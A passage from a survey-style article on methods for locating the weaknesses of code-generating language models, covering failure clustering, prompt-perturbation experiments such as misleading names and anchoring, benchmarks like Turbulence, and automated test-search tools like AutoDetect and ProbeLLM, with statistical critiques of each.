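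TIDE uses the pass and fail marks to build the tree. At each node, a language model reads the tasks and proposes several ways to divide them, without seeing any target model's answers. Software then chooses the division that makes the results within each group most uniform. If a model solves half of 100 tasks, the variance of its marks is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing the tasks into two groups of 50 with pass rates of 90% and 10% reduces the variance within each group to 0.09. A division unrelated to the model's failures would not reduce the variance. When there are several target models, the software also favors groups on which the models perform differently.

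A search that uses the marks can find patterns that are due to chance, so the held-out tasks matter even more here. TIDE's weak areas fell less than three points below average in only 4 of the 20 combinations. Its ranking of weak areas by severity also stayed much the same on new tasks, whereas EvalTree's sometimes reversed. Chen, Li and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and nobody has repeated it on code. It is still a good reason to doubt that a sensible-looking tree of skills will match where a strong model fails.

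EvalTree puts each task on a single branch, although a programming task often needs several skills. *CRAFT* (2026) divides tasks by the items in their grading rubrics, so one task can appear in several places. It built a six-level tree from 20,443 pairs of a task and a rubric item. *FailureScope* (2026) starts from 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed and groups them partly by which models fail them, which requires results from many models on the same tasks. Twelve of its models had no results for three benchmarks, so the researchers filled the gaps with each model's average. This may make those models look more uniform than they are.

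### Grouping by error instead of task

All of these methods group tasks by the skills they require, but a model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to those skills. For example, it might solve a forecasting problem correctly and then misname a column in the output. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) groups the errors instead. In ErrorMap, a language model reads a failed answer, the task, correct answers from other models, and the reference answer if there is one. It lists what a right answer needed, finds the first major error, and gives that error a short label. A second stage merges the labels into categories and assigns each error to one.

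ErrorAtlas is a list of 17 error categories produced by running ErrorMap on results from 83 models and 35 datasets, including the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. The categories come from a sample of about 7,000 failures, roughly a tenth of the total. The most common were faulty logic, missing required elements and wrong calculations. On three benchmarks meant to test difficult reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscounting or leaving out something the question asked for. A group of failed "reasoning" tasks can therefore be a poor guide to what needs repair.

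Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories covered 95.2% of the errors. Given the assigned category and a random other one, a judge model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is easy because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often plainly wrong. They also found that ErrorMap roughly reproduced an earlier human analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes on one benchmark, which is stronger evidence.

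Because ErrorMap analyzes only failures, it can't measure how often a model fails on a given kind of request. If 30% of a model's errors are wrong calculations, the benchmark may just contain a lot of arithmetic. A team can combine both kinds of grouping in a table with task groups as rows and error categories as columns. In the time-zone example, the table would show whether the failures mostly come from adding 24 hours or from many unrelated mistakes.

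### What grouping has found in code generators

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that every model fails by giving six models one attempt at each of 865 tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) and the hardest part of BigCodeBench (tasks that use external libraries). The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Coder, Mistral 3.2 24B and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. All six failed 114 of the tasks. Requiring all six to fail filters out most tasks that a model failed only through bad luck on its single attempt. If each model had an independent 50% chance of solving a task, all six would fail it only 1 time in 64.

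The researchers first checked whether the complexity of the solution explained the failures, using measures such as the length, branching and nesting depth of the reference program. On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often on tasks with longer and more branching solutions, and the best single measure accounted for 32% of the variation. On the other three benchmarks, the link was weak and not statistically significant.

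They then read the failed programs and found flawed or incomplete algorithms in 67 tasks, the wrong type of problem in 45, formatting mistakes in 42 and mishandled edge cases in 29, with some tasks counted more than once. These four patterns are failure modes rather than slices. One HumanEval task is to check whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with at least one bracket nested inside another, but all six models treated it as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance.

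Two thirds of the 114 tasks came from BigCodeBench, where Sharifloo and colleagues found many vague requests with overly strict tests. Some tests required particular column names that weren't in the request. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker models elsewhere, had the fewest failures there, often because it took requests literally. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two reserved network addresses, as programmers normally do, and failed because the tests required every address. The study doesn't count how many of the 114 failures came from such tests, so its figures for the four patterns probably overstate how often the models were at fault.

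Jha and Jha chose their groups in advance, with 15 Codeforces problems for each combination of algorithm type and difficulty level. Besides Claude Sonnet 4.6, they tested GPT-4o, which solved 46.0% of the 315 problems when asked for only code and 36.8% when asked for a plan first. With a plan, it solved none of the 15 hardest problems in dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to subproblems) and none of the 15 hardest in binary search.

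Those two zeros may be due to chance. GPT-4o solved only 9.5% of hard problems overall, and a model with that pass rate would score zero on a given set of 15 about 22% of the time. GPT-4o's lowest score for an algorithm type across all difficulty levels, 13 of 45 on greedy problems (which call for taking the best-looking option at each step), is also within the range of chance around its 36.8% average. Jha and Jha describe results for single combinations as suggestive, since one problem changes the pass rate by 6.7 points.

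Two design choices also limit what we can learn from the groups. The study put each problem with several tags into the first category that matched, so a problem that mixes techniques counts toward only one of them. The grader ran at most three public tests per program, which lets some wrong programs pass. GPT-4o is long outdated, and Anthropic has released stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared in February 2026. The study provides little evidence that either model is weak in one particular algorithm type.

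In the largest of the three studies, Nogueira and colleagues classified the compile errors and crashes of 86,726 failed programs. The programs came from seven models working on 1,651 contest-style problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-oss 120B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and three versions of Qwen2.5. The researchers note that these do not include the newest models. GPT-4.1 mini also assigned the error types. On 600 programs that two experts labeled by hand, its answer matched theirs exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and kind of error.

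With the basic prompt, missing imports made up 56.6% of compile errors in C++ but only 8.1% in Java, where the most common classes need no import. Mismatched types were the largest group in Java and Rust, at about 43% each. Models differed just as much. In C++, missing imports caused 532 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 compile errors but only 1 of GPT-oss 120B's 102. These figures may not hold for current models, since the most common error in one model can be almost absent from another.

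Some differences between languages come from how each one reports mistakes. Numbers too large for their storage type caused 44% of the crashes in Rust and no more than about 5% in the other three languages. In debugging mode, Rust stops the program when this happens, while the others usually continue with a wrong value. The models may make this mistake equally often in all four languages, but we can't tell from Nogueira and colleagues' data, which leaves out programs that ran and gave wrong answers. This may exclude most failures, since wrong answers made up 92% of GPT-4o's failures and 70% of Claude's in the Codeforces study, although those programs were in Python.

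The study also shows why fixing the labeled error may not fix the program. When the researchers gave the models the error messages and let them try again, missing-import errors disappeared in about 80% of cases, but the new version passed all the tests in only 12.4%. Most of these programs had other faults that the compiler error had hidden. A team that grouped them by their first error would greatly overestimate how much adding the imports would help.

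### Weaknesses the benchmark does not contain

Grouping can only find weaknesses in skills that the existing tasks test. DS-1000 covers seven Python libraries, so a tree built from it will have no node for database migrations or for Rust. Grouping can also miss a weakness when only a few tasks test the skill. EvalTree ignores groups with fewer than five tasks, and at τ = 60% a group of five counts as weak only if the model fails all of them. Sharifloo and colleagues note that reference solutions in their four benchmarks rarely use recursion, where a function calls itself. A weakness in recursion would therefore be hard to find by grouping those results, even though recursion errors caused 14% of the Java crashes that Nogueira and colleagues classified.

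A team can at least look for topics that a benchmark is missing. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) searches for concepts that a benchmark barely covers and concepts that a model handles badly. A simpler check is to list the kinds of requests that users make and count how many benchmark tasks match each one. Either approach can reveal, for example, that the benchmark has no tasks about database migrations, but someone must write and run such tasks to learn whether the model fails them.

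## Testing a suspected weakness by changing the prompt

A team that suspects a weakness can test for it directly, even if no benchmark covers it. They state what they think makes the target model fail, change a prompt so that the failure should appear, and compare the programs the model generates before and after the change. The suspicion can come from a programmer's intuition or from a language model given a batch of failed programs. Jones and Steinhardt took theirs from psychology. They picked four cognitive biases (systematic errors in human judgment) and asked what similar errors would look like in generated code.

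### Three steps, and why the third matters

Their method has three steps.

1. Choose a change to the prompt that should trigger the suspected error.
2. Measure how far the pass rate falls.
3. Check whether the new programs carry the signature of that error, meaning a feature that this error would produce and other errors would not.

In the time-zone example, the team might suspect that the model treats "the same time tomorrow" as "24 hours from now". To test this, it writes pairs of requests that are identical except that one names Phoenix, where the clocks never change, and the other names Denver, where they do. If the team is right, the pass rate should be lower for Denver, and the failed programs should be exactly one hour off when the clocks change and correct on other nights. If the programs fail because of a missing import, the team has found a difference between the two sets of requests,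 but not the one it predicted.

A lower pass rate alone doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because almost any change can confuse a model. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, asked models whether a description matched a piece of code. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 64% when they inserted a few lines that did nothing, while three other models lost less than one percentage point. A team that added such lines to GPT-3.5's prompts along with misleading variable names could easily have blamed the names for a drop caused by the extra lines.

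The same design can expose a bias in working programs, where the signature is the only result. For example, changing only the user's country might change which cloud provider the code calls.

### The experiments on Codex and CodeGen

Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex, an early code generator from OpenAI, and CodeGen, a smaller one from Salesforce. Both models simply continue whatever text they receive. The researchers always took the most likely next token, so each prompt produced one program.

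**Irrelevant code.** The framing effect is people's tendency to answer the same question differently when its wording changes. Jones and Steinhardt tested a rough counterpart in code models by placing an unrelated function before each of HumanEval's 164 problems. The function had a description taken from another problem and a body of one useless line. Without the added function, Codex solved 32.9% of the problems and CodeGen solved 25.6%.

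| Useless line | Codex pass rate | Codex programs with the line | CodeGen pass rate | CodeGen programs with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% | 1.5% | 79.3% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% | 2.1% | 78.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% | 4.2% | 72.6% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% | 3.6% | 64.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% | 11.0% | 58.2% |

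The signature can appear even when the prompt has no extra function, so its baseline rate has to be measured. Without the extra function, `return False` appeared in 11.5% of Codex's programs because it is a normal line in functions that return true or false. Averaged over the five lines, the baseline was 4.5% for Codex and about zero for CodeGen.

This is the most convincing of their experiments, because both the drop and the signature are large in two models. It's less clear that copying the line is a prediction error, even though it gives the user a useless program. Jones and Steinhardt raise the possibility that a model trained to continue text could be predicting correctly, since one placeholder function may well follow another on GitHub, where much of the training data came from.

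Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just heard. One test for a similar tendency in code-generation models was to put a wrong version of the requested function in the prompt. This wrong version began with the first few lines of the correct solution and ended with a loop that printed the inputs. The model then had to complete the real function, which started with the same correct lines.

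In one problem, the task is to find the elements that two lists have in common. When given the flawed version, Codex wrote a loop over the two lists and kept any element that appeared in either, so its program returned everything in the first list. The next table shows some of Codex's results.

| Correct lines given | Problems | Pass rate without flawed version | Pass rate with it | Programs with the copied loop | Exact copies |
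|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 32.9% | 34.1% | 12.8% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 127 | 47.2% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 99 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 32.3% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 47 | 70.2% | 57.4% | 31.9% | 14.9% |

Jones and Steinhardt describe the drop as consistent, but Codex's pass rate did not fall when the prompt contained no correct lines. Exact copying explains much of the effect when the prompt contained one correct line, and less of it at other line counts. Some programs with the copied loop passed the tests, so the loop is evidence that the flawed version influenced a program but doesn't show that the program is wrong. The researchers also tried a second flawed ending, which joined the inputs as text and returned the result, and found a similar pattern.

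They also ran a control to check whether the models copied the flawed function only because it had the same name as the real one. Giving the two functions different names made little difference overall, although exact copies rose from 7% to 21% when the prompt gave no correct lines.

**Order of operations.** Jones and Steinhardt based a test of Codex on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. They guessed that programs that square numbers and then add them are more common on GitHub than programs that add first, and they tried 12 combinations of such operations. Codex got 50% right in the order they assumed was more common and 17% right in the reverse order. When reversing the order led to an error, 75% of the wrong programs performed the operations in the order assumed to be more common.

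Those percentages fit six and two correct programs out of twelve, with three swaps among four new errors. If the order made no difference, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight. In a control, the researchers replaced the instruction with a comment below the function's first line. Codex then got 54.1% right overall, and 27.2% of its errors, which looks like 3 out of 11, were swaps into the common order. None were swaps the other way. These results suggest that Codex swaps the order, but nobody counted programs on GitHub, so the explanation is still a guess.

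**Misleading function names.** To test for attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question than the one asked, the researchers took simple arithmetic requests that Codex could already solve and added a contradictory function name. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that "sums its inputs called product_plus_2". On 90 such prompts, accuracy fell from 100% to about 4.5%. Accuracy started at 100% because they used only solved requests, but that selection can't account for such a large fall.

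Codex followed the name in 80% of programs when the name was in the description, 70% when it was in the function's first line below the description, and 52% when it came first. A reader could object that the request contradicts itself, so neither answer is plainly wrong. Jones and Steinhardt argue that their experiments reveal recurring kinds of error worth documenting, whichever behavior counts as correct.

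**Deleting the wrong files.** The last experiment used the same idea to look for a harmful error. The researchers asked Codex for a program that deletes every file importing *all* of the packages on a list. They expected it to check for only the first package, or for any one package, because both checks are easier to write. With one or two packages, Codex was right 90% of the time. With three or more, at least 80% of its programs would have deleted files they should have kept. The share that checked only the first package grew with the length of the list.

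The researchers graded these programs by hand and used only ten lists of each length, so a result of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 94%. When they reworded the request as a description under the function's first line, many dangerous programs remained, but far more of the output was harmless junk, such as endless import lines. The wording therefore affects how often Codex makes the dangerous error.

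They ran the last three experiments only on Codex because CodeGen mostly produced nonsense on prompts of this style.

### What newer models do

Codex and CodeGen are now of historical interest, and nobody appears to have rerun these experiments on current models, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 include work similar to parts of them.

Misleading names are the best-covered suspected weakness. Shen and colleagues gave models the first lines of a HumanEval solution, without the problem description, and asked for the rest. They renamed the functions and variables using either neutral placeholders such as `var0` or misleading names taken from an unrelated program. GPT-4o mini's pass rate fell from 88.2% with the original names to 83.9% with neutral names and 73.2% with misleading ones. For Llama 3 70B, the three figures were 62.2%, 58.3% and 40.9%. The neutral names control for the effect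 of renaming itself, and the larger drop with misleading names fits the hypothesis that such names cause additional errors.

Shen and colleagues replaced the names in a program with misleading ones from another program, then had models choose which of the two programs' descriptions fit the code. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 99% when the names were original or neutral. In another control, models had to identify a variable's type, which the surrounding code already determined. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three points, and none of the differences from the original was significant. Names seem to matter most when the answer is hard to work out from the code alone. Although the study is recent, the models it tested are old.

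In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models, though on predicting what a program prints rather than on writing one. They renamed variables, added junk code and inserted misleading comments, print statements and hints. On average across these changes, GPT-5's accuracy did not change, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 6.5% and GPT-4.1's by 22.9%. Models that reason before answering generally did better, but misleading comments alone still lowered the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3-235B, by 27.6%.

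*Seeking Specifications* (2025) is further evidence that reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1 worked out the purpose of nearly every program it was given, even after the researchers removed the meaningful function names. But in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code.

*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), the recent study most similar to the anchoring experiment, had models adapt reused code to a new project. In a Snake game, Kimi-K2 copied a faulty line that only moved the snake, although the project already had a method that also updated the snake's length and the score. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) is relevant to the idea that models fall back on familiar training examples. It describes GPT-3.5 completing code with the same bug that the project's developers had written and later fixed.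 Both examples show the predicted error pattern, but neither comes from a rerun of the 2022 tests.

A human bias may not carry over to a model. Jones and Steinhardt also gave GPT-3 general-knowledge questions with a misleading number attached, and its answers moved towards the number more often than away from it. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), newer models barely reacted to such numbers. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases when asked how many countries there are in Africa. All but one of the models showed the reverse of the human pattern in a test of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of the money or effort already spent on it.

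Telling a model to be careful may not remove a bias. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) introduced about 300 software-engineering dilemmas for each of eight biases. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) compared answers to biased and unbiased wordings of such dilemmas. Common remedies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, did not significantly reduce any single bias. The dilemmas test decisions about software projects, so they give little evidence about whether the model's code would be wrong.

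Models differ so much that a result from 2022 is only a hypothesis about a model released this year. The test is easy to rerun because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Rewording a task without changing its answer

Some prompt changes, such as rephrasing the description, renaming a variable or adding typing errors, leave the task unchanged, so a team can grade the new program with the original tests. If the model reliably solved the original prompt but reliably fails the changed one, its success depends on a detail of the prompt that should not matter.

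The best-known collection of such changes is ReCode (2023), which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) presents again as a chapter. One change, back-translation, paraphrases the description by using software to translate it into another language and back. InCoder-6B, an early code generator, solved one problem as written but failed it after back-translation. Changes to the syntax of the code in the prompt reduced performance the most overall.

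ReCode's main measure, robust pass@k, takes the worst case over several changed prompts, as *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) explains. With one program per prompt and five rewordings, a task counts as solved only if all five programs pass. This can make a model look sensitive to wording when its results just vary from run to run. A model with a 90% chance of solving a task on any attempt would pass all five only 59% of the time, even if the wording had no effect. A fair comparison also needs five runs of the unchanged prompt.

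Typing errors seem to change a model's output more than synonyms or paraphrases do. In *Code Roulette* (2025), similarity between the new program and the original dropped quickly as the number of typing errors rose, but much more slowly with the other two changes. However, the prompts with the most typing errors were almost unreadable, and the study measured only similarity, not correctness.

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested how changing prompts affected the correctness of code from ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They made the wording vaguer, added typing and formatting noise, or deleted one requirement. On HumanEval, for every ten programs that went from passing to failing, four went from failing to passing. On LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems include detailed descriptions and worked examples,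 the two numbers were almost equal.

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition, since a detail removed from the description often remains in an example. They also report 69 LiveCodeBench tasks that several models solved more often after a change to the prompt. One asks for the shortest route through a set of cities joined by roads. When the prompt included the limit on road lengths, a model subtracted the longest single road from its total, but without the limit it correctly subtracted the longest path. The researchers think the limit had led the model to the wrong method, though this explanation is an interpretation of individual cases. Two runs of an unchanged prompt would also produce equal numbers of gains and losses, so improvement across several models is better evidence than that balance.

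Deleting a requirement can change the task, because the shorter request may have more than one right answer. The same problem affects *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025), which reports that added "distracting constraints" cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by up to 68% on medium-difficulty tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's varied by less than 5%. The study classes this change among those that preserve less of the original meaning. Before calling such a failure a weakness, a person should solve the changed request and confirm that the old tests still fit it.

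Renaming a function needs similar care. If the tests still call it by its old name, every program that correctly uses the new name will fail. Shen and colleagues therefore changed the name in the tests too.

### Neighboring tasks with different answers

Other changes, such as moving the reminder from Phoenix to Denver or reversing the order of two operations, produce a new task that closely resembles the old one, so the tests must change along with the prompt. A failure on the new task shows that the model's success on the original does not extend to similar tasks, perhaps because the model memorized a solution or because the new values create a special case. It does not show that the model is sensitive to wording.

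*Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) is a benchmark of such neighbors. It has 60 question templates with gaps for numbers or pieces of text, and 100 sets of values for each template. One template asks for a function that takes a list of integers and returns the sum of the even ones from index p₁ to index p₂, inclusive. With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 8, a correct program adds up the even numbers at positions 1 to 8, counting from zero.

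Each template comes with an oracle that has the same gaps, so software can fill in 1 and 8 in both the question and the tests. The oracle first checks that the program is valid code with the requested name and number of inputs. It then runs fixed tests, such as checking that a list of odd numbers gives zero. Finally, it runs the program on random lists and compares the answers with those of a reference solution that also uses 1 and 8. For GPT-4 at its most predictable setting, the random comparison alone caught more than a quarter of all failures.

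Two experienced programmers solved one version of every question before the experiment. They found ambiguous wording and several bugs in the tests, which Honarvar and colleagues fixed.

The model L answers every version of a template Q several times. With M sets of values and N attempts at each, its correctness score is

$$\text{CorrSc}(Q,L) = \frac{1}{M \times N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{Oracle}\!\left(L_i^{\,j}(Q)\right)$$

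The oracle returns 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and $L_i^{\,j}(Q)$ is the model's *j*th answer to the *i*th version. Turbulence uses M = 100 versions and N = 5 answers per version, so a model that passes 485 of the 500 attempts scores 0.97. This score equals pass@1 averaged over the template's versions.

Honarvar and colleagues tested five models at temperature zero, where output varies least, and at each model's default temperature. The table shows the share of all 30,000 answers that passed.

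| Model | Temperature zero | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B (compressed) | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B (compressed) | 29.0% | 24.8% |
| Command | 5.6% | 6.3% |

These models are far behind current ones, and their average scores matter less here than their uneven results within a template. A score of 0.97 could mean that the model always fails three particular sets of values, or that it fails fifteen different sets once each. Honarvar and colleagues define a consistent failure as a case where a model solves at least one version of a template but fails another on all five attempts. At the default temperature, this happened on 21 of the 60 templates for GPT-4 and on 50 for CodeLlama 13B.

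One such failure involved summing the first p multiples of a number. CodeLlama 7B always solved the problem for p = 51 but always failed for p = 56, where it added only the multiples between 1 and 56.

Five attempts per version are too few to identify consistent failures reliably when output is random. Suppose a model has the same 50% chance of passing on all 100 versions of a template, so no set of values is harder than another. On average, about three versions would still fail all five attempts by chance, and the template would count as a consistent failure 96% of the time. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts would give stronger evidence but say cost limited them to five. A team can run many more attempts on just the versions that failed every time.

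The values that make a model fail can suggest a slice. Honarvar and colleagues saw no pattern in these values for most templates. But on templates where a model scored at least 0.9 without being perfect, four of the five models tended to fail when a range started at zero, when its two ends were the same, or when the ends were one apart. "Requests involving a range with at most one element" would be a usable candidate slice.

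Changing only the values in a template can make a problem harder, although Honarvar and colleagues argue that all versions of a template should be equally hard. When asked to count the subsets of size 54 in a set, GPT-4 wrote a program that listed every subset, which exhausts the computer's resources on larger sets. The same method would be fine for subsets of size two. A failure like this shows that the model chose a poor method, which easy values hide, rather than that it mishandles one particular number.

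### Whether artificial prompts matter

A model's failure matters little in practice if it occurs only on requests that nobody makes. Hardly anyone asks for the sum of the even numbers between index 1 and index 8, for example. Honarvar and colleagues admit that a programmer would let the caller choose the two positions. People also rarely ask for an adding function with "product" in its name.

Honarvar and colleagues reply that software now writes many prompts, and these can contain odd values that no person has checked. This is a good argument for testing range limits and empty lists, since programs routinely produce them. Some of Jones and Steinhardt's prompts are also less strange than they look. A file from an unfinished project often contains a function whose body is just `pass`, and an editor may send the whole file to the model.

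The objection has more force against the size of an effect. The difference Akli and colleagues found between HumanEval and LiveCodeBench suggests that short benchmark prompts exaggerate how much wording matters in detailed requests. They also used a judge model to classify whether a developer might plausibly write each changed prompt. It classified at least 96% of the prompts with vaguer words or typing errors as plausible, but only 61% of the LiveCodeBench prompts with a missing requirement. Three researchers reviewed a sample of 100 changed prompts and agreed with 86% of the model's realism classifications. A team can drop the implausible prompts and see whether the effect remains.

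To estimate how much the weakness affects users, the team also needs to know how common the trigger is. If flawed code earlier in the prompt lowers the pass rate by 20 points, and 5% of users' requests contain such code, the weakness lowers the overall pass rate by one point. The team can measure the 20-point drop with artificial prompts, but it needs a sample of real requests to estimate the 5%. Even a rarely triggered weakness may be worth fixing if it produces a program that deletes the wrong files.

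## Generating new test cases to search for failures

A search method can look for failures without the existing benchmark tasks needed to group old results, or the prior suspicion needed to decide which prompt changes to test. One language model, the test writer, creates a new question, the target model answers it, and the result influences the next question.

### AutoDetect

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this idea, has GPT-4 play three roles modeled on school exams. The Examiner divides a task such as writing Python functions into categories, each with up to six specific points to test. For each point, the Questioner writes five questions and then searches for harder ones over ten further steps. At each step it sees earlier questions with the target model's scores and is told to write one that will score low. The Assessor reads the low-scoring answers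 and suggests further points to test. The Examiner adds a suggested point if it differs enough from those already listed.

GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers and scored the target model's replies out of ten, with three or less counting as a failure. On coding questions, the failure rates of the target models, all now long obsolete, ranged from 74.8% for Llama 2 7B to 15.7% for Llama 3 70B. The rate was 32.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29.9% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

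Three people checked 150 cases, 50 of them about coding. They found 98% of the questions reasonable but only 87.3% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with GPT-4's verdict 88.7% of the time. Two of Cheng and colleagues' examples of coding failures look like faults in the questions. One request was for a function that imports all functions from Python's `os` module. The target model just imported the module, but Python 3 doesn't allow the usual import-everything command inside a function. Another request was for a function that turns a set into a list in its original order, although Python sets have no order. The complaint about Claude's answer was that its example set contained duplicates, which Python silently drops.

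A search can have a high failure rate and still be of little use. Llama 2 7B failed 95.1% of the coding questions written by OPRO, an older method that improves text by repeated trial, and 92.4% of those from AutoDetect's search steps. But when Cheng and colleagues trained the model on each method's questions, paired with GPT-4's answers, its HumanEval score rose from 13.4% to 18.7% with AutoDetect and only to 14.0% with OPRO. They think OPRO kept exploiting the same few weaknesses.

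They also repeated the whole search three times on Llama 2 7B. The coding failure rates were similar (74.8%, 75.1% and 79.2%), but they acknowledge that the problems detected varied. An area that one run misses may therefore still be weak, and a team should run the search several times before relying on its list of problems.

### How ProbeLLM chooses the next test

When the number of tests is fixed, testing more new topics leaves fewer tests for variants of known failures. New topics are needed to find more weaknesses, but a search that tries nothing else may return only unrelated failures. Variants help show whether a failure was a one-off, though a search limited to them may keep returning the same failure.

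*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) aims to maximize the total number of failures found, counting at most m from each failure mode. With m = 5, twenty failures in one mode count as 5, while five failures in each of four modes count as 20. This total is hard to optimize directly, so ProbeLLM uses a simpler rule and two kinds of search.

It starts by giving the target model questions from an existing benchmark until the model has failed some of them. Each failure becomes a starting point for both searches.

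- **Macro search** looks for new topics. Software groups the questions asked so far by meaning and picks the most typical one from each group. The test writer sees these and must write a question on a different topic.
- **Micro search** stays close to one question. The test writer changes a name, a detail or the wording but keeps the topic.

If the starting failure were the Denver reminder from the time-zone example, Micro search might generate a request for a reminder in Berlin, while Macro search might generate a request to merge spreadsheets.

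The test writer can run Python and search the web, both to write a question and to work out its reference answer. If its Python code crashes, it receives the error message and can try again up to three times. If the code still crashes, ProbeLLM discards the test.

The tests form a tree for each kind of search. Each node is one test, stored with its reference answer, the target model's reply and the verdict. A new test becomes a child of the one that it grew out of. ProbeLLM then updates two counts for every node on the path above it: N, the number of tests that have grown from that node, and E, the number of those that the target model failed. To decide where to go next, it starts at the top and scores each child v of the current node u:

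$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

In the denominators and the logarithm, the formula replaces a count of zero with 1. The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is large when few tests descend from v, and β sets its weight. ProbeLLM moves to the child with the highest score and repeats this until it reaches a node with room for another child. It uses the same rule to choose between Macro and Micro. The rule comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs.

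Suppose β is 0.5 and 12 tests have grown from the parent. One child has 6 failures in 10 tests and the other has 1 in 2. Their scores are

$$0.6 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 12}{10}} \approx 0.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 12}{2}} \approx 1.06$$

ProbeLLM picks the second child, even though its failure rate is lower, because two tests are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If the target model passes the next test there, that child's score drops to about 0.80 and the search returns to the first. According to ProbeLLM's *MCTS Search Engine* documentation, the software's default weight is 1.414, which favors little-tested nodes more strongly.

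The rule rewards failures of any kind, so finding new kinds depends mostly on Macro search. In searches that started from MBPP, the benchmark of basic Python tasks, Macro search accounted for 27% to 68% of the tests, depending on the target model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found no consistent relation between this share and the error rate, so no split is obviously best.

ProbeLLM records only one reply per test, so a random failure can lead the search into a branch where the model has no particular weakness. The mathematical argument in the paper's appendix doesn't rule this out, because it counts a failure mode as identified once the model fails at least one variant of a failed question. A model that fails 15% of all questions, with no weak area, would fail at least one of ten unrelated questions 80% of the time.

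### From failed tests to a description

When the budget runs out, ProbeLLM sorts the failures it has found. EvalTree sorts tasks by the skill they require, but ProbeLLM also takes the error into account. GPT-5.2 compares each wrong reply with the reference answer and describes the mistake. An embedding model then turns the question and this description into a single vector, so two database questions with different mistakes can be far apart.

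HDBSCAN finds where these lists are densely packed. Unlike K-means, it doesn't force every item into a cluster, so it leaves out isolated failures. Across five target models, it left out between 32% and 51% of the cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, it left out 37%, compared with 61% of the cases that AutoDetect had found. These leftovers are worth keeping, since they would include any real weakness that the search tested only once or twice.

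A language model then writes a description of each cluster. It is given a few failures from the center, which show the typical mistake, and some from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. Without these pairs, the description tends to be too broad. For example, given only three failed reminder requests, the language model might write that the target model can't schedule reminders. Pairing a failed request for Denver with a correctly handled one for Phoenix, which doesn't observe daylight saving time, suggests that the clock change causes the failure.

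In one failure described in the paper, the target model was asked for a library database without redundant data. It created a separate table of authors but also stored the author's name in the table of books, so correcting a name in one table would leave the other out of date. To turn this failure mode into a candidate slice, a team has to restate it in terms of the request, for example "requests for a database design without redundancy".

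The clusters also depend somewhat on HDBSCAN's settings. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tried a range of settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one of them. On average, these pairs shared a cluster in 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the target model. The researchers describe the clusters as robust, which seems too strong for models near 55%.

### What ProbeLLM found from MBPP questions

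Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran 100 tests per benchmark on each of 12 models, using GPT-5.2 to write the tests. In the searches that started from MBPP, error rates ranged from 32% for GPT-oss 20B to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Grok 4.1 Fast at 39%, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 46% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62%. These tests cost 8 to 9 cents each on average, and no benchmark averaged more than 10 cents. A search of 100 tests therefore costs about $10 or less, which is little compared with the cost of having people check the results.

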